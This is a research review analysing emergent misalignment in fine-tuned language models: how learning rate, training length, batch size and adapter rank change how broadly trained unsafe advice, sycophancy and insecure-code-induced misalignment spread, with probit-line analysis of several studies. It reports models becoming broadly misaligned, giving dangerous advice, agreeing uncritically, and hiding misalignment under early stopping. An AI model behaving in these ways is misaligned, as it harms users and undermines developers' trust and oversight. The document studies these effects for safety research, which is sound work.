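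*DataRx* (2026) compares a higher and a lower learning rate for task-specific fine-tuning. The higher rate generally gave better accuracy on the task itself, so any narrower generalization at the lower rate may only mean that the model learned less.

A fair comparison needs runs with the same in-domain rate, but two runs rarely match exactly. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore trained many models, plotted each one's out-of-domain rate against its in-domain rate, and checked whether changing the settings moved models along a common line or off it.

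### The probit line

The method comes from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on images like those in their training set with their accuracy on images from elsewhere. One comparison, across 1,060 models, used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs, and CIFAR-10.2, a later set collected in much the same way. A straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the later set ($R^2 = 0.997$). Changing the model's size, the regularization or the optimizer settings, stopping early, or training on as little as 1% of the data moved models along the line but not off it.

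The line is straight only on the probit scale, where a rate $p$ becomes $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard normal curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of 1, and 98% has a probit of 2 (more exactly, 97.7%). The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a line on it never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%. The relationship is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

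where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the in-domain rate, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the out-of-domain rate and $\beta_1$ is the generalization slope. With an intercept of $-0.5$ and a slope of 0.6, chosen only for illustration, the line gives these rates:

| In-domain rate | Its probit | Out-of-domain probit | Out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

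A developer who lowers the learning rate and gets 84% in-domain instead of 98% reduces the trained behavior by 14 percentage points there and by 22 points elsewhere. That may be a good trade, but the relationship between the two rates hasn't changed. A setting that narrowed generalization would give a lower rate elsewhere for the same in-domain rate, such as 35% elsewhere at 84% in-domain.

In this method, each run gives one point, and differences in learning rate spread the points out. The learning rate doesn't have a slope of its own. The test is whether the points from low and high rates fall on the same straight line.

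### How well the line fits

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B, and Falcon Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the other four. They studied unsafe advice, which they trained on medical or extreme-sports questions, and sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), which they trained on legal or medical questions. They tested each behavior on the training subject and on several others, such as cooking and home repair for unsafe advice.

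The researchers varied the learning rate from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ for all five models. The highest learning rates can badly damage a model, so the rule that excludes evaluations with 25% or more degenerate responses matters most there. At the lowest learning rates, a run may produce no unsafe answers at all, and an unsafe-answer rate of zero has no finite probit. The researchers therefore calculate the rate for $k$ unsafe answers out of $n$ as $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$, which turns 0 out of 256 into about 0.2%, with a probit of $-2.9$.

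The paper reports fits pooled across all five models for 14 pairs of training and test subjects, each with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. The $R^2$ for medical advice and home repair was 0.97. Fits to each model separately had a median $R^2$ of 0.93 for unsafe advice and 0.97 for sycophancy.

These figures make the fit look somewhat better than it is. The lowest learning rates produce almost no learning and the highest produce nearly complete learning, so any behavior that spreads at all will have some points near the bottom of the plot and some near the top. A line through two such groups fits well even if the points within each group are scattered.

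A harder test is to fit the line on four models and predict the fifth. The median $R^2$ then fell to 0.67 for unsafe advice, but was 0.94 for sycophancy. An $R^2$ of zero is no better than guessing the left-out model's average, and 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scored below zero. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.94 probably reflects how widely the rates vary more than how accurate the predictions are. With errors this large, a setting could also cut the out-of-domain rate by five points, at the same in-domain rate, without standing out in the pooled data.

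The clearest exception is OLMo-3-7B. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medical questions, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. If the out-of-domain rate is 31% when the in-domain rate is 50%, raising the in-domain rate to 98% would raise the out-of-domain rate to 43% in OLMo-3 and to between 61% and 79% in the others. The line differs between models, so a developer who wants to predict how far a behavior will spread should calibrate the line on the model in question.

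There is less evidence on training length than on learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-14B when they varied the number of epochs (1 to 3), the batch size (8 to 64), the number of training examples (2,048 to 6,144) and the weight decay. They fitted separate lines for different amounts of data, adapter ranks and weight decays, but report no separate slopes for epochs or batch size. Their configuration lists a single random seed. The claim that longer training doesn't change breadth therefore rests on one model and fairly short runs.

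All the out-of-domain tests for unsafe advice ask for advice on another subject, so they don't show whether open hostility in ordinary conversation follows the same line as unsafe advice. The judge was also strict. It marked 25.4% of 547,156 answers to medical and home-repair questions as unsafe, while 4.3% counted as misaligned under the rubric from Betley and colleagues' original study. The line still held when the rubric changed, with slopes between about 0.56 and 0.70 under three judging procedures.

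### Why learning rate and training length might be interchangeable

Learning rate and training length should have similar effects. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that as the learning rate falls, training approaches a continuous flow. Halving the rate then doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given loss but produces about the same model. Both settings determine how far the model moves along one path, and the learning rate changes the path only when the steps are large.

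*BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tests a method of preventing emergent misalignment, relies on roughly this equivalence. Its standard runs lowered the learning rate steadily from $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero over one epoch. Its longer runs used a constant $3.75 \times 10^{-5}$, the average of that schedule, to keep the total size of the updates in the first epoch about the same.

However, a common path doesn't have to be a straight line on the probit plot. A model could learn the trained behavior first and generalize it to other subjects later, in which case the path would run sideways before turning upward. Training at any learning rate would follow the same bent path, and stopping at the bend would give a narrow model. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

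Zhang and colleagues tracked misalignment against training loss instead of the in-domain rate. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several datasets, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad answers from a chemistry forum. In most cases, each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. This is what one would expect if models became broadly misaligned to the extent that they learned the data.

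Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, but none gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower training loss. The largest apparent improvement was about 17 points on a 100-point scale when measured with 24 questions, but about 4 points with 200 everyday questions and about 2 points with 320 questions about harm.

Training loss explained only part of the variation in alignment scores between runs, though. Its correlation with the score was 0.84 on the 320 questions about harm, which corresponds to about 71% of the variation, and 0.51 on the 200 everyday questions, or about 26%. Some of the remaining variation must be sampling noise, but schedules could account for more of it on the everyday questions, where the correlation was weaker.

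The 29 schedules were also less varied than their number suggests. Cyclic schedules with the same learning rate setting produced very similar loss curves, and the curves for the other schedules eventually converged. If training progressed in nearly the same way under each schedule, it isn't surprising that the results were nearly the same. All the runs also used low-rank adapters.

Askin and colleagues give some support for this from different data. Their results changed little for learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$. For Llama-3.1-8B, most of the effect appeared in the first epoch. The average misalignment rate across their combinations of training and test prompts was 31.9% after one epoch, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three.

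### Batch size and epochs in studies of safety loss

Batch size is hard to study separately because it changes the number of steps. In one epoch, a batch size of 16 gives eight times as many updates as a batch size of 128. The Llama-2 experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* used one epoch throughout, and the share of highly harmful responses was:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
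|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Smaller batches mostly did more damage. The larger number of updates could explain part of this, but not all of it. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes training on 100 harmless examples chosen for their tendency to weaken safety. Harmfulness rose with learning rates above $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and then leveled off, but it peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. If only the number of updates mattered, the smallest batches should have done the most harm.

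Training for more epochs didn't reliably raise the rate. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, it was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. For Llama-2, it was 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%.

We can learn little about the probit line from these results. The harmful responses came from the loss of earlier safety training. The training data were harmless, so these responses were not the trained behavior spreading to new prompts, and there is no in-domain rate of harm to compare them with. This is why a table of harm by learning rate or batch size can't settle whether those settings change breadth.

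### Results that seem to leave the line

The strongest evidence against a single line comes from insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports measurements of both the ability to write insecure code and misalignment on unrelated prompts, taken at checkpoints throughout runs of about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) had fully learned the coding task by step 8 and showed no detectable misalignment. It became misaligned over the remaining steps while the in-domain measure stayed the same, so the run moved straight up on the probit plot.

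Other runs were less extreme. In the seven that showed the effect, the models had completed an average of 93% of their task learning by the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment. The lowest figure was 75%.

The learning rate had a similar effect on GPT-4o. Cutting it to 3% of the default preserved 97.7% of performance on the coding task, but the difference in alignment score between models trained on insecure and secure code fell by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale.

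It is unclear whether this result refutes the line, because on the probit scale a small loss of task performance fits the line only if the model starts near the ceiling. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the out-of-domain rate falls from 20% to 5%. The in-domain probit must then fall by 1.34. If the in-domain rate started at 90%, it would drop to 48%, but if it started at 99.9%, it would drop only to 96%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives task learning as a percentage of the total change in a code-security score, not as a rate of insecure answers, so its results can't be placed directly on the plot.

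The method used to find safe checkpoints may also exaggerate the delay. It picks the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. A small amount of misalignment can go undetected, and one noisy checkpoint can make the onset look later than it was. These problems probably account for some of the delay but are unlikely to explain a run in which the task was complete by step 8 of 40.

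In the same runs, the answer also depends on which out-of-domain behavior the researchers measure. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the decline followed task learning fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.62. On the study's main alignment test, the average correlation was 0.07. Developers who used only one of these tests could therefore reach different conclusions about whether breadth grows with task learning.

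A workshop paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, tracked Qwen2.5-7B at every checkpoint and found another difference in timing. When the model trained on flawed medical data, hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behavior appeared. With flawed mathematics data, hallucination rose but malicious behavior never appeared. A short run on the medical data could therefore look narrow on a test of malicious behavior but broad on a test of accuracy.

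Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tests this with system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that encourage bad behavior. Under three such prompts, an early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the 21–27% of a copy trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, however, stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the secure-code model.

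The study's results on medical advice, where stopping early didn't help, agree much better with Mukherjee and colleagues. All 12 models became misaligned, and on average the last safe checkpoint came after only 38.6% of the fall in training loss. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line on advice, where it has support, but not on code, which provides the main evidence against it.

### Evidence from forgetting and from image recognition

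Research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, also suggests that learning rate can matter even when the amount learned is the same. *Forgetting in Language Models* finds that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting even when training continues to the same loss on the new task, though the benefit levels off as the rate gets very small. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which smaller learning rates did less damage to general abilities at comparable performance on the new task.

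*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) introduces a learning rate schedule called FINCH. It takes small steps on high-loss batches, which are most common early in training, and larger steps as the loss falls. FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% on average while keeping accuracy on the new task competitive with standard fine-tuning. Simply lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but it made the model less accurate on the new task.

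Forgetting an ability is different from learning to give harmful advice everywhere. But the model also learned its good behavior on ordinary questions earlier, so a schedule that protects old abilities might protect that behavior too. Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because the schedules they tried changed the learning rate according to the step number, not the loss. A much harder test of the line would be to train on bad medical advice with FINCH and compare out-of-domain rates at the same in-domain rate.

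Image recognition also has cases where the line doesn't hold and in-domain accuracy barely predicts out-of-domain accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumors in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital outside the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies noisy training labels, combined with many input features irrelevant to the task, as one reason better accuracy on familiar data can come with worse accuracy elsewhere. The datasets behind the persona line are unusually clean, since every answer shows the same behavior. A real dataset in which a few percent of the answers are harmful by accident might follow the line much less closely.

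### Is there a sudden transition?

If misalignment arrived all at once, a developer could stop training just before it. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Edward Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes in rank-one adapters, which they looked for by tracking how the adapter's direction turned during training.

Rao and colleagues repeated the measurement. For one of the adapter's vectors, written $v_t$ at step $t$, they compute the cosine between $v_{t-5} - v_t$ and $v_{t+5} - v_t$. The cosine is $-1$ when the vector moves in a straight line, because its past and future positions lie on opposite sides of its present one, and $+1$ when it completely reverses direction. A sudden turn therefore appears as a spike in the cosine.

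They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. A spike appeared near step 200 in the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misalignment, and the later phases had no similar spike. The adapter's path also wavered throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is a good reason not to use such a spike as an alarm, but it isn't decisive evidence against a transition. Training has to find a direction for a new adapter in the first phase, and later phases start with one, so a spike in the first phase alone is not very surprising. Also, the spike came from a rank-one run, but the misalignment rates that Rao and colleagues compare it with seem to come from their rank-32 runs. The step sizes differ a lot too, since with the usual scaling $\alpha/r$ is 256 for the rank-one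 adapter and 2 for the rank-32 adapter, so a turn that looks sudden in the rank-one run might be gradual in the rank-32 runs.

A sudden change in output can also come from a gradual change inside the model. Suppose a model chooses between a safe and a harmful answer, and the harmful answer's score relative to the safe one rises steadily from $-4$ to $4$ during training. Under softmax, the probability of the harmful answer rises from 1.8% to 98.2%, and 76 of those 96 points come in the middle half of training. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) documents this effect in a small model, SmolLM-360M. Its apparent jumps in word choice were smooth changes passing through the steep part of this curve. The experiment didn't involve misalignment, but a judge that counts only answers below a threshold would make such a curve even steeper.

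Rao and colleagues also tested whether training on safe examples could reverse the misalignment. In their first experiments, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. Longer answers give a model more tokens to learn from at each step and also teach a conspicuous style, so step counts are a poor way to compare how quickly a model learns two datasets unless their answers have similar lengths.

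## Does a lower adapter rank make behavior spread more?

The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment trained all of their open-weight models with low-rank adapters. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, their list of experiments for others to try, includes changing the adapter rank and training without an adapter. Several groups have since varied the rank, and their results conflict. Drake and Eberstadt found much more misalignment at low ranks when they trained on insecure code, while Mukherjee and colleagues found that rank made almost no difference when they trained on bad medical advice.

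### Four ranks on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code at ranks 1, 8, 32 and 64. They asked each model the original study's eight questions, none of which is about code, and sampled 800 answers per model.

| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure-code rate | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
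| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

The rates for prose matter because a model trained on code often answers in code, even when asked about its wishes. Such an answer is unlikely to count as misaligned, so a model that writes more code can look safer than it is. Dividing the overall rate by the rate within prose suggests that coherent prose made up about 66% of the answers at rank one and 42% at rank 64. This smaller share of prose explains part of the eightfold fall in the overall rate, but the rate within prose still fell fivefold.

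The percentages correspond to about 83 misaligned answers at rank one and 10 at rank 64, a gap too large to attribute to sampling. Neighboring ranks are harder to tell apart. The 95% intervals based on the counts overlap for rank one (8.4% to 12.7%) and rank 8 (5.8% to 9.4%). These intervals are also too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the answers are independent even though each question has 100 of them.

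Each rank also has only one training run, and runs at the same rank can differ a lot. Elsewhere in the paper, rank-32 adapters gave misalignment rates of 3.4% and 4.75%, compared with 5.1% here. Drake and Eberstadt excluded one run from another experiment because only 1 of its 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned. That is 0.4%, compared with 6.6% for rank 32 in the table, although the run may have started from the base model, in which the effect is weaker. The prose rate at rank 64 is between 0.4% and 6.6%, so the drop from rank 32 to rank 64 could be chance. The rates at ranks 1 and 8 are above 6.6%.

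The cosine between the model's activation drift and the persona direction is better evidence that rank one is different, because it doesn't depend on how often the model answers in code. It was 0.17 at rank one, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64, and negative under full fine-tuning.

Activations moved less along the persona direction at rank 32 than at rank one, so the cosine did not fall only because higher-rank adapters make more changes of other kinds. In the singular-value toy, it falls for that reason alone, because the persona part of the update stays the same size. At rank one the activations moved 88 units in total and 15.1 along the persona direction. At rank 32 they moved about 79 units in total and 8.8 along that direction. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank-32 training with five seeds, the movement along the persona direction averaged 7.9, with a spread of 1.2, so the rank-one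 value is far outside the variation between seeds at rank 32.

It is less clear that, as Drake and Eberstadt suggest, the higher-rank models learned the narrow task better. The insecure-code rate was the same at ranks 1 and 32, so the rise depends mostly on the single run at rank 64. The rate is also a poor measure of learning. When they tracked a similar rate during full fine-tuning, it ended at 10.8% for a model trained on insecure code and 9.7% for one trained on *secure* code. At one checkpoint, the secure-code model had the higher rate, 17.2% against 10.6%. Because the measure barely separates these two models, we can't use it as the in-domain rate needed to place the four ranks on a probit plot.

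### Could the learning rate or the scaling explain the trend?

Drake and Eberstadt used $\alpha = 64$ and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for their other adapters, but they list the rank comparison as an exception and don't report either setting for its four runs. If the settings changed with rank, the trend could partly reflect step size.

Suppose first that they didn't change. With rank-stabilized scaling, the factor $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ is 64 at rank one, 22.6 at rank 8, 11.3 at rank 32 and 8 at rank 64. This seems to give the rank-one adapter much larger steps, but it also has only one direction to change. At the first step, AdamW moves each entry of $B$ by about the learning rate $\eta$, however large the gradient is. If a row of $A$ applied to the input gives a number of typical size $c$, each coordinate of the adapter's output changes by up to about

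$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\cdot r\cdot \eta c = \alpha\sqrt{r}\,\eta c.$$

The first step is then up to eight times *larger* at rank 64 than at rank one. With constant settings, the higher-rank adapters would probably have learned faster. More learning usually brings more misalignment, so constant settings would have worked against the trend Drake and Eberstadt found.

The trend is weaker evidence that rank matters if they used a higher learning rate or a larger $\alpha$ at low ranks, as other researchers have. For example, Rao and colleagues placed rank-32 adapters throughout the model, but trained a single rank-one adapter with a much larger scaling factor and twice the learning rate. Comparing those two setups would mix the effects of rank, scaling, learning rate and the number of adapters.

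Only 79% of answers at rank one were coherent, which is consistent with too large a step size. But the activations moved about as far at rank one as at rank 32, so any difference in step size probably wasn't extreme. Because the settings are missing, it is unclear how much of the trend is due to rank.

### A second sweep on insecure code

About a year earlier, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) proposed a similar capacity explanation, in which a constrained adapter amplifies a persona the model already has instead of building a new skill. Cundy predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter can't learn much and a very large one can learn the skill directly.

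Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds at each rank. The loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. On average, misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50, and fell at higher ranks.

This matches the prediction but not the results of Drake and Eberstadt, who found the most misalignment at rank one and almost none at rank 64, which is close to the rank where misalignment peaked in Cundy's results. The capacity explanation can fit both results if adapters become too small to learn the task at different ranks in the two setups. This makes the explanation hard to refute with raw misalignment rates.

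The lowest-rank models had a higher loss on the task, so they had learned less, which could explain their lower misalignment. The rise in misalignment from rank 2 to rank 50 therefore doesn't need a capacity explanation. The fall in misalignment above rank 50 is more interesting because the models kept getting better at the task.

But the fall in misalignment may have other causes. Models with a lower loss answered in code more often, and the judge tended to score code as incoherent, so those answers didn't count as misaligned. Cundy also had to store the model at lower precision for ranks above 192 to fit it in memory. The capacity explanation implies that misalignment should largely disappear once the adapter has enough capacity, but it was still statistically significant at the highest ranks.

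The absolute rate was only about 2%, and most of it came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Questions about gender roles and an unhappy marriage followed different patterns. With so few questions, the peak could be specific to those questions. Repeating the sweep with many more questions would help.

### Smaller models

Drake and Eberstadt repeated their comparison on the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank one. A low rank is therefore not enough to make insecure code cause broad misalignment.

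These results are weak evidence about larger models, though, because a misalignment rate that is already close to zero at rank one has almost no room to fall at higher ranks. The flat results would be stronger evidence if a smaller model had shown substantial misalignment at every rank.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the effect appears abruptly between 14 and 32 billion parameters. But a gradual increase could look much the same in their results, because they tested no model size in between, ran each rank only once, and used a judge that counts only answers past a threshold.

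### Eight ranks on medical advice

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ranks while accounting for how much each model learned. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice at ranks 1, 2, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, and with full fine-tuning, over a wide range of learning rates. For each rank and each of five other subjects, including cooking and home repair, they fitted a probit line to the in-domain and out-of-domain rates of unsafe advice.

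The adapters' slopes differed from the full fine-tuning slopes by at most 0.13. A rank-one adapter has 1/256 as many trainable parameters as a rank-256 adapter, so this is a demanding test of the idea that small adapters generally spread behavior more.

With their constant scaling factor, the first step still grows in proportion to the rank, according to the estimate above. The learning-rate sweep makes up for this, because a run with larger steps should mostly land farther along the same line. The design can therefore separate rank from step size even if the right learning rate for each rank isn't known in advance.

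A slope difference of 0.13 is small but not negligible. On the illustrative line with an intercept of $-0.5$ and a slope of 0.6, raising the slope to 0.73 raises the out-of-domain rate from 54% to 59% when the in-domain rate is 84%, and from 76% to 83% when it is 98%. The second increase is 0.26 on the probit scale, compared with 0.86 for the insecure-code models' drop from 15.8% to 3.1% within coherent prose. An effect that large on medical advice would probably have been visible.

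Training only the last three layers, rather than all of them, lowered the slope by a median of 0.28. The method can therefore detect other influences on breadth, so the slopes aren't similar across ranks just because the slope never changes.

Two ranks could still have the same slope but different intercepts, and the one with the higher intercept would then spread the behavior more at every in-domain rate. For example, with a slope of 0.6 and an in-domain rate of 84%, lowering the intercept from $-0.5$ to $-1$ lowers the out-of-domain rate from 54% to 34%. A difference this large would probably have prevented the close fits that Mukherjee and colleagues got when they pooled different training configurations, but they could have missed a smaller one.

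The sweep used one seed, as the insecure-code ladder did. This matters less here because each slope depends on many runs at different learning rates, so an unusual run has less influence. But the sweep covers only one model and one harmful dataset, and it provides no direct evidence about insecure code.

### Harmless behaviors

If low capacity generally pushes training toward broad changes, the effect should also appear with harmless behaviors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, taught a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to solve two kinds of spatial puzzle by writing out the steps. In one, the model had to work out which side of an observer a landmark was on, and in the other, how two items were positioned relative to each other. They trained adapters of rank 1 and rank 16 with the same data, learning rate and scaling factor.

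Both adapters learned the puzzles. The rank-one adapter solved 100% of the first kind and 98.8% of the second, and the rank-16 adapter solved 99.7% and 94.5%.

Both models also applied what they had learned to questions it didn't fit. Before this training, the model correctly answered 94% of questions about which of two points on a map was closer to a third, and 92% of the same questions reworded as comparisons of products by price and weight. With either adapter, it got at most 2% right. It treated the questions as puzzles about relative position and gave answers such as "upper-right" when it should have named a point. The rank-one model also often got stuck repeating its last steps.

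Each adapter was trained only once, and the behavior spread almost completely at both ranks, so a moderate effect of rank could have gone unnoticed. But the extra capacity at rank 16 clearly didn't produce a narrow solution. The training data had more influence. When Yang and colleagues trained an adapter only on the landmark puzzles, it used the same method on the relative-position puzzles and got 6% right. Training on both kinds of puzzle fixed that, but not the problem with distances.

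The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that a rank-one adapter is too small to learn a dedicated skill. The adapter in this experiment learned a multi-step procedure with 676,416 trainable weights spread over all 24 layers. Rank-one adapters on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-32B have about 8.4 million. Insecure code may still be harder to learn separately from the persona, but a small number of trainable weights isn't enough reason to think so.

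Cheng and Lippl gave language models a ranking task in which they had to infer the order of pairs they weren't trained on, so better performance means broader generalization. Full fine-tuning generally did better than low-rank adapters, and so did training only the final readout layer, which leaves the model's internal processing unchanged. These results don't fit a simple rule that less freedom to change the model means broader generalization. However, the comparison is between training methods, not adapter ranks, and some of the difference could come from how well each method learned the original pairs.

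### What rank-one adapters show

Research on emergent misalignment often uses rank-one adapters because they make the change in the model small enough to study. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Anna Soligo and colleagues produced broad misalignment in 2025 with rank-one adapters at a middle layer. Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B with a single rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice.

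These experiments show that an adapter writing to a single direction at one place in the network can be enough to cause broad misalignment, because the later layers turn this change into harmful answers on many subjects. This would be surprising if broad misalignment required a separate change for each subject. It fits well with the idea that the model already has something like a misaligned persona, which a simple change can strengthen.

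But this doesn't show that low rank causes the behavior to spread. To show that, a higher-rank adapter would have to learn the financial advice equally well but spread the behavior less. Rao and colleagues also found broad misalignment with rank-32 adapters, but the two setups differ in other ways, so comparing their rates is a poor test of the effect of rank.

Training at rank one does not guarantee a broad change either. Drake and Eberstadt found almost no misalignment when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code at rank one, although training the same model on financial advice with a single rank-one adapter did cause misalignment. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B shows a similar contrast between bad medical advice and insecure code. In both cases, changing the data made more difference than changing the rank did in the medical advice comparison.

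The 14-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code with a rank-one adapter might be an example of a narrow rank-one solution, but we'd need to know whether it reliably writes insecure code when asked for ordinary code. If it doesn't, it may have stayed aligned because it learned little.

### Can both main results be right?

The studies differ in nearly everything that might matter.

| | Drake and Eberstadt | Cundy | Mukherjee and colleagues |
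|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Training data | Insecure code | Insecure code | Bad medical advice |
| Adapter ranks | 1 to 64 | 2 to 512 | 1 to 256 |
| Out-of-domain test | General questions | General questions | Advice on other subjects |
| What they compare | Raw rates | Raw rates | Slopes across learning rates |
| Seeds | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The difference in data is probably the best explanation for the conflict. Drake and Eberstadt argue that capacity matters only when the task is far from general misalignment, as insecure code seems to be in Qwen2.5-32B. Bad medical advice is closer, so any method that fits it should also produce broad misalignment. They did not test adapters on medical advice, but their account predicts that both low-rank and high-rank adapters will spread the behavior. Mukherjee and colleagues' results agree with this prediction,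 at least in a smaller model.

Model size may also explain why the results differ. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the rank only at 14 billion parameters, where Drake and Eberstadt also found no effect of rank. Perhaps a lower rank would also make bad medical advice spread more in a 32-billion-parameter model. Neither study can separate the effect of model size from that of the training data.

Differences between the out-of-domain tests could also matter. A low rank might make a model more likely to express hostility in conversation without making it more likely to give dangerous cooking advice. The eight general questions give a model more chances to show hostility, while the advice questions mostly measure whether the model repeats the trained behavior on another subject.

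For insecure code, the effect seems less likely to disappear when the models are matched on how well they learned the task. Cundy found that higher-rank adapters learned the code better, and the same was probably true for Drake and Eberstadt, at least if they used the same settings at every rank. Training the low-rank models until they caught up should then make them more misaligned, widening their gap with the high-rank models. This argument fails if the low-rank runs used larger steps and had learned more than the high-rank runs.

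In Qwen2.5-32B, training on insecure code probably spreads misalignment more with rank-one adapters than with high-rank ones. The evidence doesn't support the general claim that a lower rank makes a trained behavior spread more. With advice data, raising the rank probably won't make the behavior much narrower.

The most useful next experiment would apply the method of Mukherjee and colleagues to the model and data of Drake and Eberstadt. Researchers could train Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at ranks 1, 8 and 64, with six learning rates per rank and three seeds per learning rate, for a total of 54 runs. For each run, they would measure how often the model writes insecure code in response to new coding requests and how often it gives misaligned prose answers to general questions.

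If the rank-one models were more misaligned than the others at the same in-domain rate, rank would be the cause. If all three ranks were equally misaligned at the same in-domain rate, the original trend must have come from step size, unequal learning or chance. Repeating the experiment with bad medical advice would then show whether rank matters there too in a model of this size.

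## Is full fine-tuning just a very high-rank adapter?

Full fine-tuning can make the same weight changes as an adapter of the highest possible rank, which is 5,120 for a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix. But the two methods take different training steps, so they may reach different solutions. Drake and Eberstadt argue that this happens with insecure code, where low-rank adapters move Qwen2.5-32B toward the persona direction and full fine-tuning moves it away.

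### What each training step can change

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix. Under plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning changes the matrix by $-\eta G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With an adapter, the layer's weights are $W_0 + sBA$, where $s$ is the scaling factor, and only $A$ and $B$ can move. From the gradients that Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, derive for the two factors, a small step changes the weights by about

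$$-\eta s^2\,(BB^{\top}G + GA^{\top}A).$$

$B$ starts at zero, so at first only the second term is nonzero. It keeps the part of the gradient along the $r$ input directions in $A$, which are random at the start, and drops the rest. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the adapter a gradient compressor.

At rank 5,120 the compression loses nothing, but the step still differs from a full fine-tuning step. A random square $A$ stretches some directions up to about four times as much as the average and shrinks others almost to zero. As $B$ grows, the term $BB^{\top}G$ also gives larger steps to output directions that the adapter already uses.

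A small example shows the effect of this feedback. Two separate directions have constant gradients of 1 and 2, and each has an adapter $ba$ that starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. After half a unit of training time, full fine-tuning has moved them by 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 2. The adapters have moved them by 0.59 and 1.81, a ratio of 3.1. An adapter of any rank therefore concentrates more than full fine-tuning does on whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. If that is the persona direction, the feedback alone could make an adapter rely on it more than full fine-tuning does. This is only a conjecture, and AdamW would weaken the effect because it evens out step sizes.

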